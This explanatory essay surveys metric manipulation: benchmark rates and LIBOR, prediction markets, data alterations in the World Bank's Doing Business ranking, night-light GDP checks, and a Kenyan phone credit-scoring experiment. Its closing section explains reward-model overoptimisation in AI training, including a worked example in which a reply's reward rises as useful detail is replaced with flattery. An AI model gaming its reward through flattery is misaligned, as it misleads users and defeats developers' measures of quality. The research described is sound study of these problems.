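To deter even the trader with the largest exposure, the weight must never exceed γ*s* divided by that exposure. Since the weights must add up to 1 on average, this is possible only if the largest exposure is no greater than γ times the total expected trading. LIBOR would have fallen far short of this condition even if the banks had based it on real loans.

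Even when the administrator can prevent all manipulation, it usually shouldn't. One of their examples has ten traders, γ = 1, exposures from −5 to 5, and trade sizes evenly spread between 0 and 1. Every honest price is equally informative, so equal weights would be best if nobody manipulated, with an average squared error of 0.10. But under equal weights everybody manipulates, and their formula gives an error of 0.20. Weights of *s*/5 stop all manipulation and reduce the error to 0.167. The best rule of the kind they try raises the weight more steeply, to *s*/4, and holds it constant for trades above 0.5. One trader in five now manipulates, but the error falls to 0.160 because the administrator makes better use of the honest small trades.

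That is a small gain for tolerating a fair amount of cheating, and a regulator who cares about public trust might well prefer the clean version. The flat section also has a practical weakness, because a trader can split one large trade into several smaller ones to get more weight. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator can't detect this, the best rule is the ordinary volume-weighted average, in which a trade's weight is proportional to its size.

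*Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) finds that whether a median is better than an average depends on what makes manipulation expensive. Suppose a benchmark is based on five prices of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. If the cost depends on how far prices move, the average is harder to manipulate. Raising the median from 100 to 101 takes a one-point change in one price, while raising the average to 101 takes five points of movement. But if moving a price costs the same however far it goes, the median is harder to manipulate. A manipulator could raise the average to 110 by moving one price by 50 points, but would have to move three prices to raise the median that far. When both kinds of cost matter, a trimmed average can be best.

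A repo borrower's cost of distorting the rate depends mainly on the size of the distortion, so these two papers support SOFR's weighting by volume more than its use of a median. A median does protect against data errors, which neither paper models. For LIBOR, the choice of rule hardly mattered, because a bank that changed its quote risked punishment but otherwise paid almost nothing under any rule.

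### Markets can be moved too

A price from real trades is only as robust as the market it comes from. Hernando-Veciana describes an attack on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency lending platform that valued collateral at its market price. A trader spent $10 million pushing up the price of a token, used the token as collateral to withdraw more than $116 million, and defaulted.

Economists have often argued that such distortions don't last, because other traders can profit by correcting them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose whether to place a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, place one that lowered it by five, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour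 for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

Other traders pushed the prices part of the way back, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly. The effect was still visible after 60 days. This may be because some traders treat a price rise from 50% to 55% as evidence that the event is more likely. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders and more activity, or if another platform offered a bet on the same question.

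Manifold's pricing formula makes the cost of an attack easy to calculate. If its reserves for a question are 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, the price is 50%, and raising it to 55% takes a bet of about 10.6 units of currency. If 50% was the right probability, the manipulator can expect to lose only about 0.5 units, since the shares are still worth most of what they cost. With 100 times the reserves, the bet and the expected loss are both 100 times as large.

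Users of the main markets could only give their winnings to charity, so they may have had less reason to correct a wrong price. But Rasooly and Rozzi got broadly similar results in a follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. The shocks were small enough to look plausible, so larger ones might have faded faster. Manifold had only about 10,000 active users, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long a distortion would last in a market with trillions of dollars of daily lending. It is much better evidence of what could happen if someone built a benchmark on a thin market and relied on other traders to correct distortions.

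## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

From 2003 to 2019 the World Bank, which lends to developing countries and advises their governments, published Doing Business, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. Unlike the banks that supplied LIBOR's numbers and profited from the result, the World Bank collected its data from outside experts and was not itself ranked. Its managers still developed an interest in where countries placed.

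According to the World Bank's *Data notes*, the 2020 edition covered 190 economies and had 41 indicators in ten topics, such as starting a business, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. More than 15,000 lawyers, accountants, officials and other experts answered questions about an imaginary company. For starting a business, the company was a limited liability company in the country's largest business city, with five owners and 10 to 50 employees. The experts estimated the procedures, days and fees needed to set it up, assuming that the founders knew all the rules, wasted no time and paid no bribes. The standard case made countries comparable, though few real firms may look like it. For a typical topic, 14% of economies also had only one or two respondents.

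The World Bank put nearly every indicator on a common scale with the formula (worst − *y*)/(worst − best), where *y* is the country's value. It averaged the indicators within each topic, then averaged the ten topics with equal weights and ranked countries by the result.

### Reforms aimed at the indicators

One of the four indicators for starting a business was the minimum capital that founders had to deposit, as a percentage of national income per person. If the scale runs from 400% at worst to zero at best, a country that requires 200% scores (400 − 200)/400, or 50 out of 100. Abolishing the deposit raises that score to 100. The indicator makes up a quarter of the topic score, and the topic makes up a tenth of the overall score, so the country's overall score rises by 50 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 1.25 points.

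Cutting the deposit required to register a company could raise a country many places in the ranking. In the 2018 edition, a difference of nearly one point moved China seven places, as Machen, Jones and colleagues show in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), a report by the law firm WilmerHale. Yet if most of a country's small businesses are sole traders or never register, few of them would have paid the deposit.

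A government could apparently have cut its recorded minimum capital requirement to zero, without reducing the actual requirement, by moving the payment deadline to the fourth month after incorporation. The Bank counted only money due before registration or within three months of incorporation.

Officials could also look up which change would help most, because the World Bank's *Ease of Doing Business Scores* page offered a spreadsheet that let anyone alter an indicator and see the country's new rank. When a score is a weighted sum, a government has good reason to start with the points that are easiest to gain.

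Sandefur and Wadhwa report in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that Rwanda had a ministry devoted to improving its rank, and that better scores didn't reliably predict better answers in the Bank's own surveys of firms. But abolishing a pointless deposit does help the few founders who would have paid it, so such reforms are only partly gaming.

### Changes of method

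In January 2018 Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, told the Wall Street Journal that he had lost faith in the integrity of the index, and apologised to Chile. Chile's rank had fallen under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and risen under her conservative successor, which Romer attributed to changes in the index's method. Romer, who left the Bank that month, wrote a few days after the interview that he had seen no sign of manipulation and had not meant to suggest any.

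In *Doing Business*, a post on his website, Romer recalculated Chile's rank using only the indicators available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. Chile fell by 5 places, compared with 21 in the published rankings. He warned that other fixed sets of indicators would give different ranks, and that year-to-year changes were partly random.

Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the index, denied that the changes targeted Chile. In Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018), he pointed out that Chile had made 2 reforms over four editions, while Mexico had made 8 and Colombia 6. This gap may well explain the fall of 5 places, but it doesn't explain the other 16 very well, because a ranking with fixed indicators also reflects other countries' reforms, at least where they affect those indicators.

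*On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018), an outside audit, found a reasonable justification for every change of method and no manipulation of the data for Chile or 12 comparison countries. Of 11 major changes, seven lowered Chile's score relative to the average economy and four raised it. The audit's figures for the overall score add up to a loss for Chile of only about 0.4 points out of 100 relative to the average. Such a small loss can still lower a country's rank by several places when many others have similar scores.

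India's rank moved the other way, from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi advertised the rise to investors. In the Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India’s Rise* (2018), Sandefur and Wadhwa rescaled India's scores whenever the method changed. For example, India scored 81.25 for access to credit under an old method and 65 under the new one, so they multiplied its later credit scores by 1.25. On this basis, India rose by only 5 places. They thought the difference from the official rise was due more to new countries entering the sample than to changes of method.

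Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the Bank, replied in the World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business* that the Bank had added only one country to the ranking in four years, Somalia, which ranked last. He attributed India's rise to its reforms, including eight in the past year. He seems right that Somalia can't explain the jump. But Sandefur answered in another post for the Center for Global Development that the Bank had revised India's 2017 score from 55.27 to 56.05 after publication. India would have ranked 123rd that year with the revised data, so 7 of the 30 places it rose came from comparing a new figure with an outdated one.

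Devarajan also defended the changes themselves. External reviewers had asked for broader indicators in 2013, and the Bank had consulted widely before adding them. Keeping an index's method fixed makes old and new figures comparable, but it limits what the index covers. Changing the method is risky, though, because the people who choose when to change it can often see who will gain.

The Doing Business team had proposed a new way to score the protection of minority investors and would normally have consulted governments before using it in a later edition. Machen and colleagues report that in 2019 Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was by then a director in the Bank's research department, brought the change forward after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Djankov maintained that the change made the report more accurate, but admitted that he may have been wrong to introduce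 it without telling governments first. The Bank's later management also considered the new method technically sound. A change of method can therefore improve a ranking and still be used to game it, if someone times the change to hurt or help a particular country.

### Changes to the data inside the Bank

In June 2020, members of the Doing Business team told their managers that the data in two editions had been improperly altered. Internal auditors interviewed 15 team members for the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of these said they had done so. Over three editions, the team made 112 changes after circulating the draft within the Bank, none with documented approval from senior managers. Eleven users could also unlock a country's finished data, and the system kept no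 record when they did, whereas Washington's police software logged such edits.

The Bank then hired WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. In 2017 it had been asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that their rank didn't reflect their reforms. The draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th. Machen and colleagues describe three attempts to improve this:

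- Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had the team add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons.
- The team considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores in place of a weighted average. This would have raised other countries as well.
- Team leaders then looked for individual data points that were open to question and that they could change without affecting other countries. They altered three, one of which was the credit China received for a law on secured lending. China gained nearly one point and returned to 78th.

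The second idea failed because a rule that applies to every country is hard to change in favour of one without affecting the others' scores. A judgement about a single Chinese law avoided this problem, and it was easy to defend because expert opinions differed.

The investigators concluded that the pressure came from Kim's aides, presumably at his direction, and from Georgieva and Djankov. They found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered an improper change. Kim said his staff may have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it. Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, Niepelt reports in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not believe him, citing emails and building access records. The investigators did not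 accuse Chinese officials of anything improper.

For the 2020 edition, the team's draft list of the most improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. After a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov said two senior officials responsible for the region had prompted this, but they denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the index measured, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would improve the country's results.

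Azerbaijan's score fell by nearly two points when the team withheld credit for reforms in three topics. Djankov suspected the government of influencing the experts who supplied the data, and he stood by the decision even though the team had checked the data and confirmed most of the reforms. ThePrint reported in December 2020 that, after the data were corrected, Saudi Arabia was no longer the top improver and Azerbaijan was among the top ten improvers.

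Morck and Shou audited the 2015 to 2017 editions and concluded in June 2018 that the Bank's internal reviews made it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate one country's data. Bank staff had altered China's data eight months earlier. The audit couldn't have found this because it didn't cover the affected edition, but Morck and Shou's confidence in the reviews was misplaced.

This was a case of *capture*, in which the body that produces a metric comes to serve the interests of those it judges. The Bank needed capital from some of the governments it ranked, sold advice to others and wanted to show that its advice worked. It cancelled Doing Business in September 2021, when it released WilmerHale's findings, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). The investigators had recommended using outside audits, releasing the underlying data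 to researchers and keeping the rankings within the team until they were final. This last measure might have prevented the China changes, because Kim's aides and Georgieva would not have known that China was about to fall in the rankings.

### What the ranking achieved

Doing Business recorded over 3,500 reforms, including 314 in its peak year, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability's *Ease of Doing Business*, which is critical of the index. The Bank counted these reforms itself, and governments would have made some of them anyway, but there is evidence that the ranking prompted others. Morck and Shou quote an Indian newspaper report that Modi ordered faster reforms because of India's low rank. They also describe Rwandan reforms, designed to raise the country's standing, that dealt with construction paperwork and with delays at customs and in connecting firms to the electricity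 grid.

These governments could learn what to fix from an indicator that counts the steps needed for a building permit, but not from a single figure such as economic growth. This is a reason to publish the indicators, but not to combine them into a rank. The 2013 external review recommended dropping the overall ranking, but the Bank kept it. Morck and Shou argue that politicians and journalists pay more attention to ranks than to anything else. They are probably right, but that attention also gave the Bank's managers a reason to care whether China came 78th or 85th.

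### Business Ready

The Bank launched a successor, Business Ready, in 2024. It covers ten topics and scores countries separately on their regulations, their public services and how efficiently the two work in practice. The World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* (2024) places economies in groups instead of ranking them overall. The data come from surveys of firms as well as from experts, according to the World Bank's *Business Ready*. A government that abolishes a rule nobody follows may still gain points for its regulations, but it should find it much harder to improve what firms report. The Bank has also published a manual of its procedures and safeguards, whereas some of the rules Djankov overrode had never been written down.

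The 2025 edition, published that December, covers 101 economies, up from 50. The Bank plans to reach 164 by the end of 2026, according to AzRanking's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services*. Azerbaijan scored 94.1 for its financial regulations but 77.5 for how efficiently they work. This gap is common, and Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that the average efficiency score was 10% lower than the average regulation score.

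Separate scores reduce the reward for manipulating any one figure but don't remove it. When the first edition appeared, Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey* named Hungary, Estonia and Singapore as the leaders in the three categories, and anyone can average the scores into a single ranking. The Bank also still depends on the governments it assesses.

### Night lights as a check on growth figures

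The light a country emits at night, measured by satellite, is a much plainer indicator that doesn't depend on the government's own reports about its economy. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared changes in this light with reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. GDP tends to rise as the lights get brighter in both democracies and autocracies, but the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so one that actually grew by 2% would report about 2.7%.

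Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, also used night lights and estimated the exaggeration at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. The two estimates are compatible, since a 35% exaggeration adds 0.5 to 1.5 points when true growth is between about 1.4% and 4.3%.

In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez reports that other differences between autocracies and democracies can't explain the result. Autocracies may, for example, have different industries, or fewer people in cities or with electricity, which could affect how much light a given amount of growth produces. The gap also widens before elections and in years of low growth, when governments have more reason to exaggerate.

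According to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, the excess growth is concentrated in government spending and public investment and is largely absent from international trade, which other countries can check. This pattern looks a lot like manipulation, but a government that really did spend more on weapons or dams might also report growth that produces little light. Martinez uses democracies as the baseline, so his estimate is too low if they exaggerate too.

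The 35% is an average over many countries and years, so it can't establish that a particular government lied. Firms can also produce goods in one place and report the income in another, as Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* notes. Lights are hard to fake partly because little has depended on them. If lenders rewarded brightness, a government could leave the street lights on, though it would have to pay for the electricity. Even unmanipulated light data can't show how long it takes to register a company or which rule causes the delay.

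## A phone-data experiment in Kenya

Most estimates of what it costs to manipulate a metric are guesses. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured these costs by paying people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones.

The experiment imitated lending apps that are popular in Kenya, where about 27% of adults had a digital loan outstanding in 2018. These apps record how applicants use their phones, and a formula turns the records into a credit score. Borrowers who work out the formula can make themselves look creditworthy. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then taken $30,000 in a day.

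Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave cash rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that logged calls, texts, battery level and other activity, but not what people said or wrote. From these logs they calculated over 1,000 numerical *features*, such as the number of texts sent in a week.

In some weeks participants got a fixed payment, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered to pay them for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if a formula classed them as, say, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard formula or one designed to withstand gaming. They also randomly chose whether to hide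 the formula or show it in full, with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. They had surveyed everyone's income beforehand, so they could compare each payment with what that person should have received.

### What it costs to move a feature

Each extra cent per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week. Each extra cent per person called in working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people, so the number of texts was 49 times as responsive to payment. That ratio is very uncertain, because the standard errors are 16.1 texts and 0.28 people. Neither effect is clearly different from zero on its own. Together, though, the responses to payment across all the behaviours were much too strong to be chance.

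Björkegren and colleagues turn these responses into costs by assuming that changing a feature by *d* units costs a person *cd*²/2, where *c* differs between features. A person who earns *b* cents per unit then changes the feature by *b*/*c* units. The table gives some of the estimates for a person of ordinary gaming ability.

| Feature | Cost *c* | Change if each unit pays one cent |
|---|---|---|
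| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| People called in working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |
| Variation in texts sent between weekdays | 28.15 | 0.04 |

Participants could increase the number of texts they received almost as easily as the number they sent, presumably because they could ask friends to text them. Those who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask someone to call.

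People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy as those at the 10th. Self-described technical skill explained little of this, since people who rated their skills as advanced found it only 9% easier. A lender would therefore struggle to predict who would game its formula.

The number of texts sent is about as simple as a metric can be, yet it was the easiest to change of all the features measured. The phone's exact count prevents false recording, but it doesn't stop people from sending pointless texts. The variation in texts between weekdays is much more complicated and seems much harder to change, although a unit of variation isn't directly comparable with a text.

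Some of that difficulty may exist only because people don't know the easiest method. Suppose someone sends five texts every weekday, then sends 20 extra on Monday. The standard deviation across the five days rises from 0 to 8. The study estimates that sending 20 extra weekday texts costs about 10 cents in effort, while raising the standard deviation by 8 costs about $9. Both estimates can't be right, because the same 20 texts produce both changes. Participants probably hadn't noticed this method, and borrowers with months to practise might well find it. The model leaves out such links because the researchers set the effects of one feature on another to zero, since they couldn't measure most of them precisely.

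The very high cost estimates are also unstable. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the cost for the average length of evening calls is 19 in the preliminary estimates and 19,761 in the final ones. The estimates for texts sent and for their variation between weekdays hardly changed. The method raises the cost estimates of poorly measured features, so a huge cost may mean only that the researchers detected no clear response.

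### Fitting the formula to behaviour after people respond

The standard formula used the weights that best predicted income from people's normal phone use. It started at 301 shillings, added 0.63 for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 for each text sent. High earners in the sample tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, but sending fewer texts does not raise a person's income.

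The robust formula uses the weights that will best predict income once people have responded to them. With one feature, let *x* be a person's normal behaviour, *y* the payment they should receive and γ their gaming ability. If the formula pays *a* plus *b* per unit, behaviour becomes *x* + γ*b*/*c*. The standard method chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the average of

(*y* − *a* − *bx*)²,

while the robust method minimises the average of

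(*y* − *a* − *b*(*x* + γ*b*/*c*))².

The researchers estimated *x* from the weeks with fixed payments and *c* from the random payments. They averaged over the range of gaming ability they had found instead of using a new participant's own γ. The method applies Frankel and Kartik's argument for underweighting movable data, using measured costs and several features.

For income, the robust formula reduced the weight on texts sent from 0.40 to 0.11 shillings, or 73%, but reduced the weight on calls by only 13%. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

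### What disclosure cost

The next table shows how far each formula's payments typically were from the correct amounts, in dollars (root mean squared error). The errors are averaged over income and the other traits the researchers tried to predict.

| Formula | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. About 75% of the measured effects on behaviour were in the rewarded direction when people could see the formula, compared with 39% when they couldn't. Switching from a hidden standard formula to a published robust one would raise a lender's error by 9.3%. Björkegren and colleagues emphasise that figure, but the robust formula's error was 11% higher when people could see it than when it was hidden.

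These figures have changed between drafts. The first public version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the loss from disclosure at 23% for the standard formula and about 8% for the robust one. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), by the same researchers, gave 17% and 6%. The robust formula lost less than the standard one in every draft. All the drafts describe the same experiment, so the changes presumably come from the analysis.

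Among people who could see the formula, the robust formula had an 11% smaller error than the standard one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance. The incentive to game the income formula was tiny, since by the study's estimates an ordinary participant facing the standard version would send about 11 fewer texts and gain less than five cents by doing so.

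The model also greatly overestimated how badly gaming would hurt the standard formula. It predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust formula was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding formulas that are prone to gaming, so it may not need precise cost estimates. This is plausible, and it would make the approach much more practical.

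### How far the result carries over to lending

Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, which the researchers attribute to observing a small group of fairly similar people for a short time. As a result, even when nobody games the formula, its error is only about 1% smaller than the error from paying everyone the average. The main results compare the two formulas with each other, not with a flat payment, so they don't establish that a published income formula would be worth using.

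The researchers also selected traits to predict partly because their two formulas differed enough, a criterion that wasn't in the original plan. They acknowledge that this favours traits whose formulas are sensitive to gaming. The 11% advantage is therefore probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen traits.

Each formula used at most three features, partly so that people could read it on a small screen. A real credit score may use many more, which would make it harder to understand but give borrowers more features to manipulate. The payments were similar to the typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80, but participants had only a week to respond to each formula. Someone who can borrow repeatedly, or under many names, has much more reason to experiment.

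A coding error also slightly distorted the assumed range of gaming ability until the last week, and the researchers later found better cost estimates than those they had used. They calculate that the median robust formula still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version. These problems seem much less serious than the weak predictions.

### Dropping the features that are easy to move

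A lender could avoid most of this work by excluding features that are easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues object that this rule treats every feature as either effortless or impossible to change, and discards useful information. Average battery level, for example, was among the better predictors but is easy to raise by keeping the phone plugged in.

Their own simulation makes dropping features look better than this objection suggests. They used the measured costs to predict the error of several formulas after disclosure, in dollars:

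| Formula | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.876 | 4.988 |
| Standard, using only the harder half of features | 3.602 | 4.991 |
| Standard, using only the hardest quarter | 3.615 | 4.999 |
| Robust, with costs guessed by survey respondents | 3.644 | 4.989 |
| Robust, with measured costs | 3.591 | 4.975 |

For income, dropping the half of the features that are easier to manipulate achieves 96% of the robust formula's improvement. For intelligence, it is slightly worse than doing nothing, but all five formulas are within three cents of each other. The extra modelling hardly seems worthwhile in either case. However, these figures are predictions from a model that overestimated the damage to standard formulas in the experiment.

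Choosing what to drop still requires some idea of the costs. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, yet a robust formula based on the predictions gave about 81% of the predicted improvement for income. A rough survey may therefore be a sensible first step for a lender that can't afford a field experiment.

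### Keeping the formula secret

Keeping the standard formula secret worked well in the experiment. People who knew only that they should look like a high earner often changed the wrong things, and the formula's error was only about 3% larger than in the weeks with fixed payments. The error was also smaller than when either formula was published, which fits Manheim's view that secrecy suits one-off uses.

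But the researchers never gave anyone a hidden formula for a trait after showing them the formula for that trait. Real borrowers can compare notes, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed only to watch which applications succeeded. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from finding out why a lender turned them down, and European data protection law requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The robust formula had a slightly smaller error even when hidden, so a lender that wants secrecy could still use it to limit the harm from a leak.

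### Retraining after people adapt

Companies often combine secrecy with retraining, or refitting the formula to recent data, as the education ministry did each year. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues with three features, half the people find gaming ten times as easy as the rest. The first formula relies heavily on feature 1, and its squared error rises from 0.25 on the original data to 4,198 once people respond. The retrained formula drops feature 1 and uses the other two, so people game those, and the error is 1,491. Feature 1 now looks reliable again, so the next formula uses it, and the error rises to 4,215. A robust formula has an error of 6.86 from the start.

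The researchers chose these numbers to make gaming very damaging. If the company makes a small change to the retraining and fits each new formula to all the data collected so far, the error falls to 10.1 at the second retraining and eventually settles at 7.2, about 5% above the robust formula's. But the errors in the first two rounds are still 4,198 and 1,491, which a lender might not survive.

They also simulated retraining on only the latest data, using the costs measured in Kenya. After about four rounds, the retrained formulas did nearly as well as the robust one, but then they got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained formula eventually did worse than the original would have without retraining.

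## Training rewards for AI: answer checkers and learned reward models

Participants in the Nairobi experiment had a week to work out how to raise a score, whereas an AI model in training may make millions of attempts. Developers often choose between two kinds of metric for the reward. A *verifiable reward* comes from an exact check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. A *reward model* is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. It can score any output, but an exact check works only for tasks with a known answer or runnable tests.

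### One maths question and one request for advice

Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. An exact check reads the final answer from an agreed place in the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is 5,050 and 0 otherwise. The check ignores the rest of the reply, so a confident explanation that ends in 5,000 earns nothing. But a lucky guess earns full credit, and so does a correct answer with reasoning that nobody can follow.

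Another user asks whether to leave a secure job and spend their savings on opening a café. There is no answer key for this. The developer could check that the reply mentions savings, but that has little to do with whether the advice is good.

To train a reward model, the developer shows people pairs of replies and asks which they prefer. The model, a neural network, gives each reply a score, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance that people prefer A is 73%.

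The reward model can score both the café advice and the maths answer. However, people tend to like clear and confident explanations, so it may give a well-presented 5,000 a higher score than a messy 5,050. It covers much more than the exact check, but a model in training has many more ways to influence the score it gives.

### Why the true score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is pushed hard towards a high score from a reward model. Paying people to rate the results at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of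 the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

The experiments used two methods to raise the small reward model's score. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* replies and the one with the highest score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its replies score higher. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the small reward model's score kept rising.

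To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the KL divergence. This is zero if the optimised model gives every reply the same probability as the original model did, and it grows as the two models move apart. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation cancels it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 0.66. If a better reward model reduces β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and occurs at about 1,400 replies.

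The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in gold score on its own. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of the reward model's score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score keeps rising.

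Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer advice in that data may usually be better because it covers more of what the user needs to know. The reward model learns to score longer replies higher, and optimisation then produces replies far longer than any in the data. Eventually the extra length makes the advice worse, but the score keeps rising.

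A developer can collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If the curve for reinforcement learning holds at each stage, splitting the same total distance into *k* stages adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score. Going from one reward model to four therefore helps as much as going from four to 16. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages are very short.

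The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what is good for them. The experiment didn't test deliberate manipulation either, because the researchers thought their models were too weak to attempt it. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is at most weak evidence against Wang and Huang's conjecture that more capable agents will degrade their own evaluation, because it compares only two models of that generation.

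*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted those curves too. Penalising length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Its new formula, which accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

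### The geometry of the fall, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general explanation, which doesn't depend on language or on learned reward models. It treats each possible way of behaving as a point in a space with boundaries, because an agent can't do more of everything at once. Training moves the agent in whichever direction raises the reward fastest. As long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises true quality fastest, true quality rises too. When the agent reaches a boundary, it has to turn and move along the boundary, and the new direction may lower true quality.

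Suppose a reply to the café question contains *u* units of useful detail and *f* units of flattery, and has room for only 10 units in total. Its true quality is 2*u* − *f*, but its reward is 2*u* + 3*f*. At the start of training, the reply contains one unit of each.

| Stage | Useful detail | Flattery | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Reply is full | 4.2 | 5.8 | 25.8 | 2.6 |
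| End of training | 0 | 10 | 30 | −10 |

While the reply has room, it gains both detail and flattery, and its true quality rises. Once it is full, only replacing detail with flattery raises the reward further. Gaining the last 4.2 points of reward this way lowers true quality by 12.6 points.

This suggests stopping early. The reward rises by 3.6 for each unit of distance until the reply is full, but only by 0.7 after that. Karwowski and colleagues prove that continuing is safe only while the rate of increase is at least sin θ times the steepest possible rate, where θ is the largest possible angle between the directions of the reward and true quality. The angle here is 83 degrees, so the developer should stop when the rate falls below 3.58, which happens when the reply is full.

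But the developer has to know how wrong the reward could be. A developer who believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would continue as long as the rate was above 0.63, and would end up with nothing but flattery. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgement of the true reward. Both seem difficult for something as vague as good advice.

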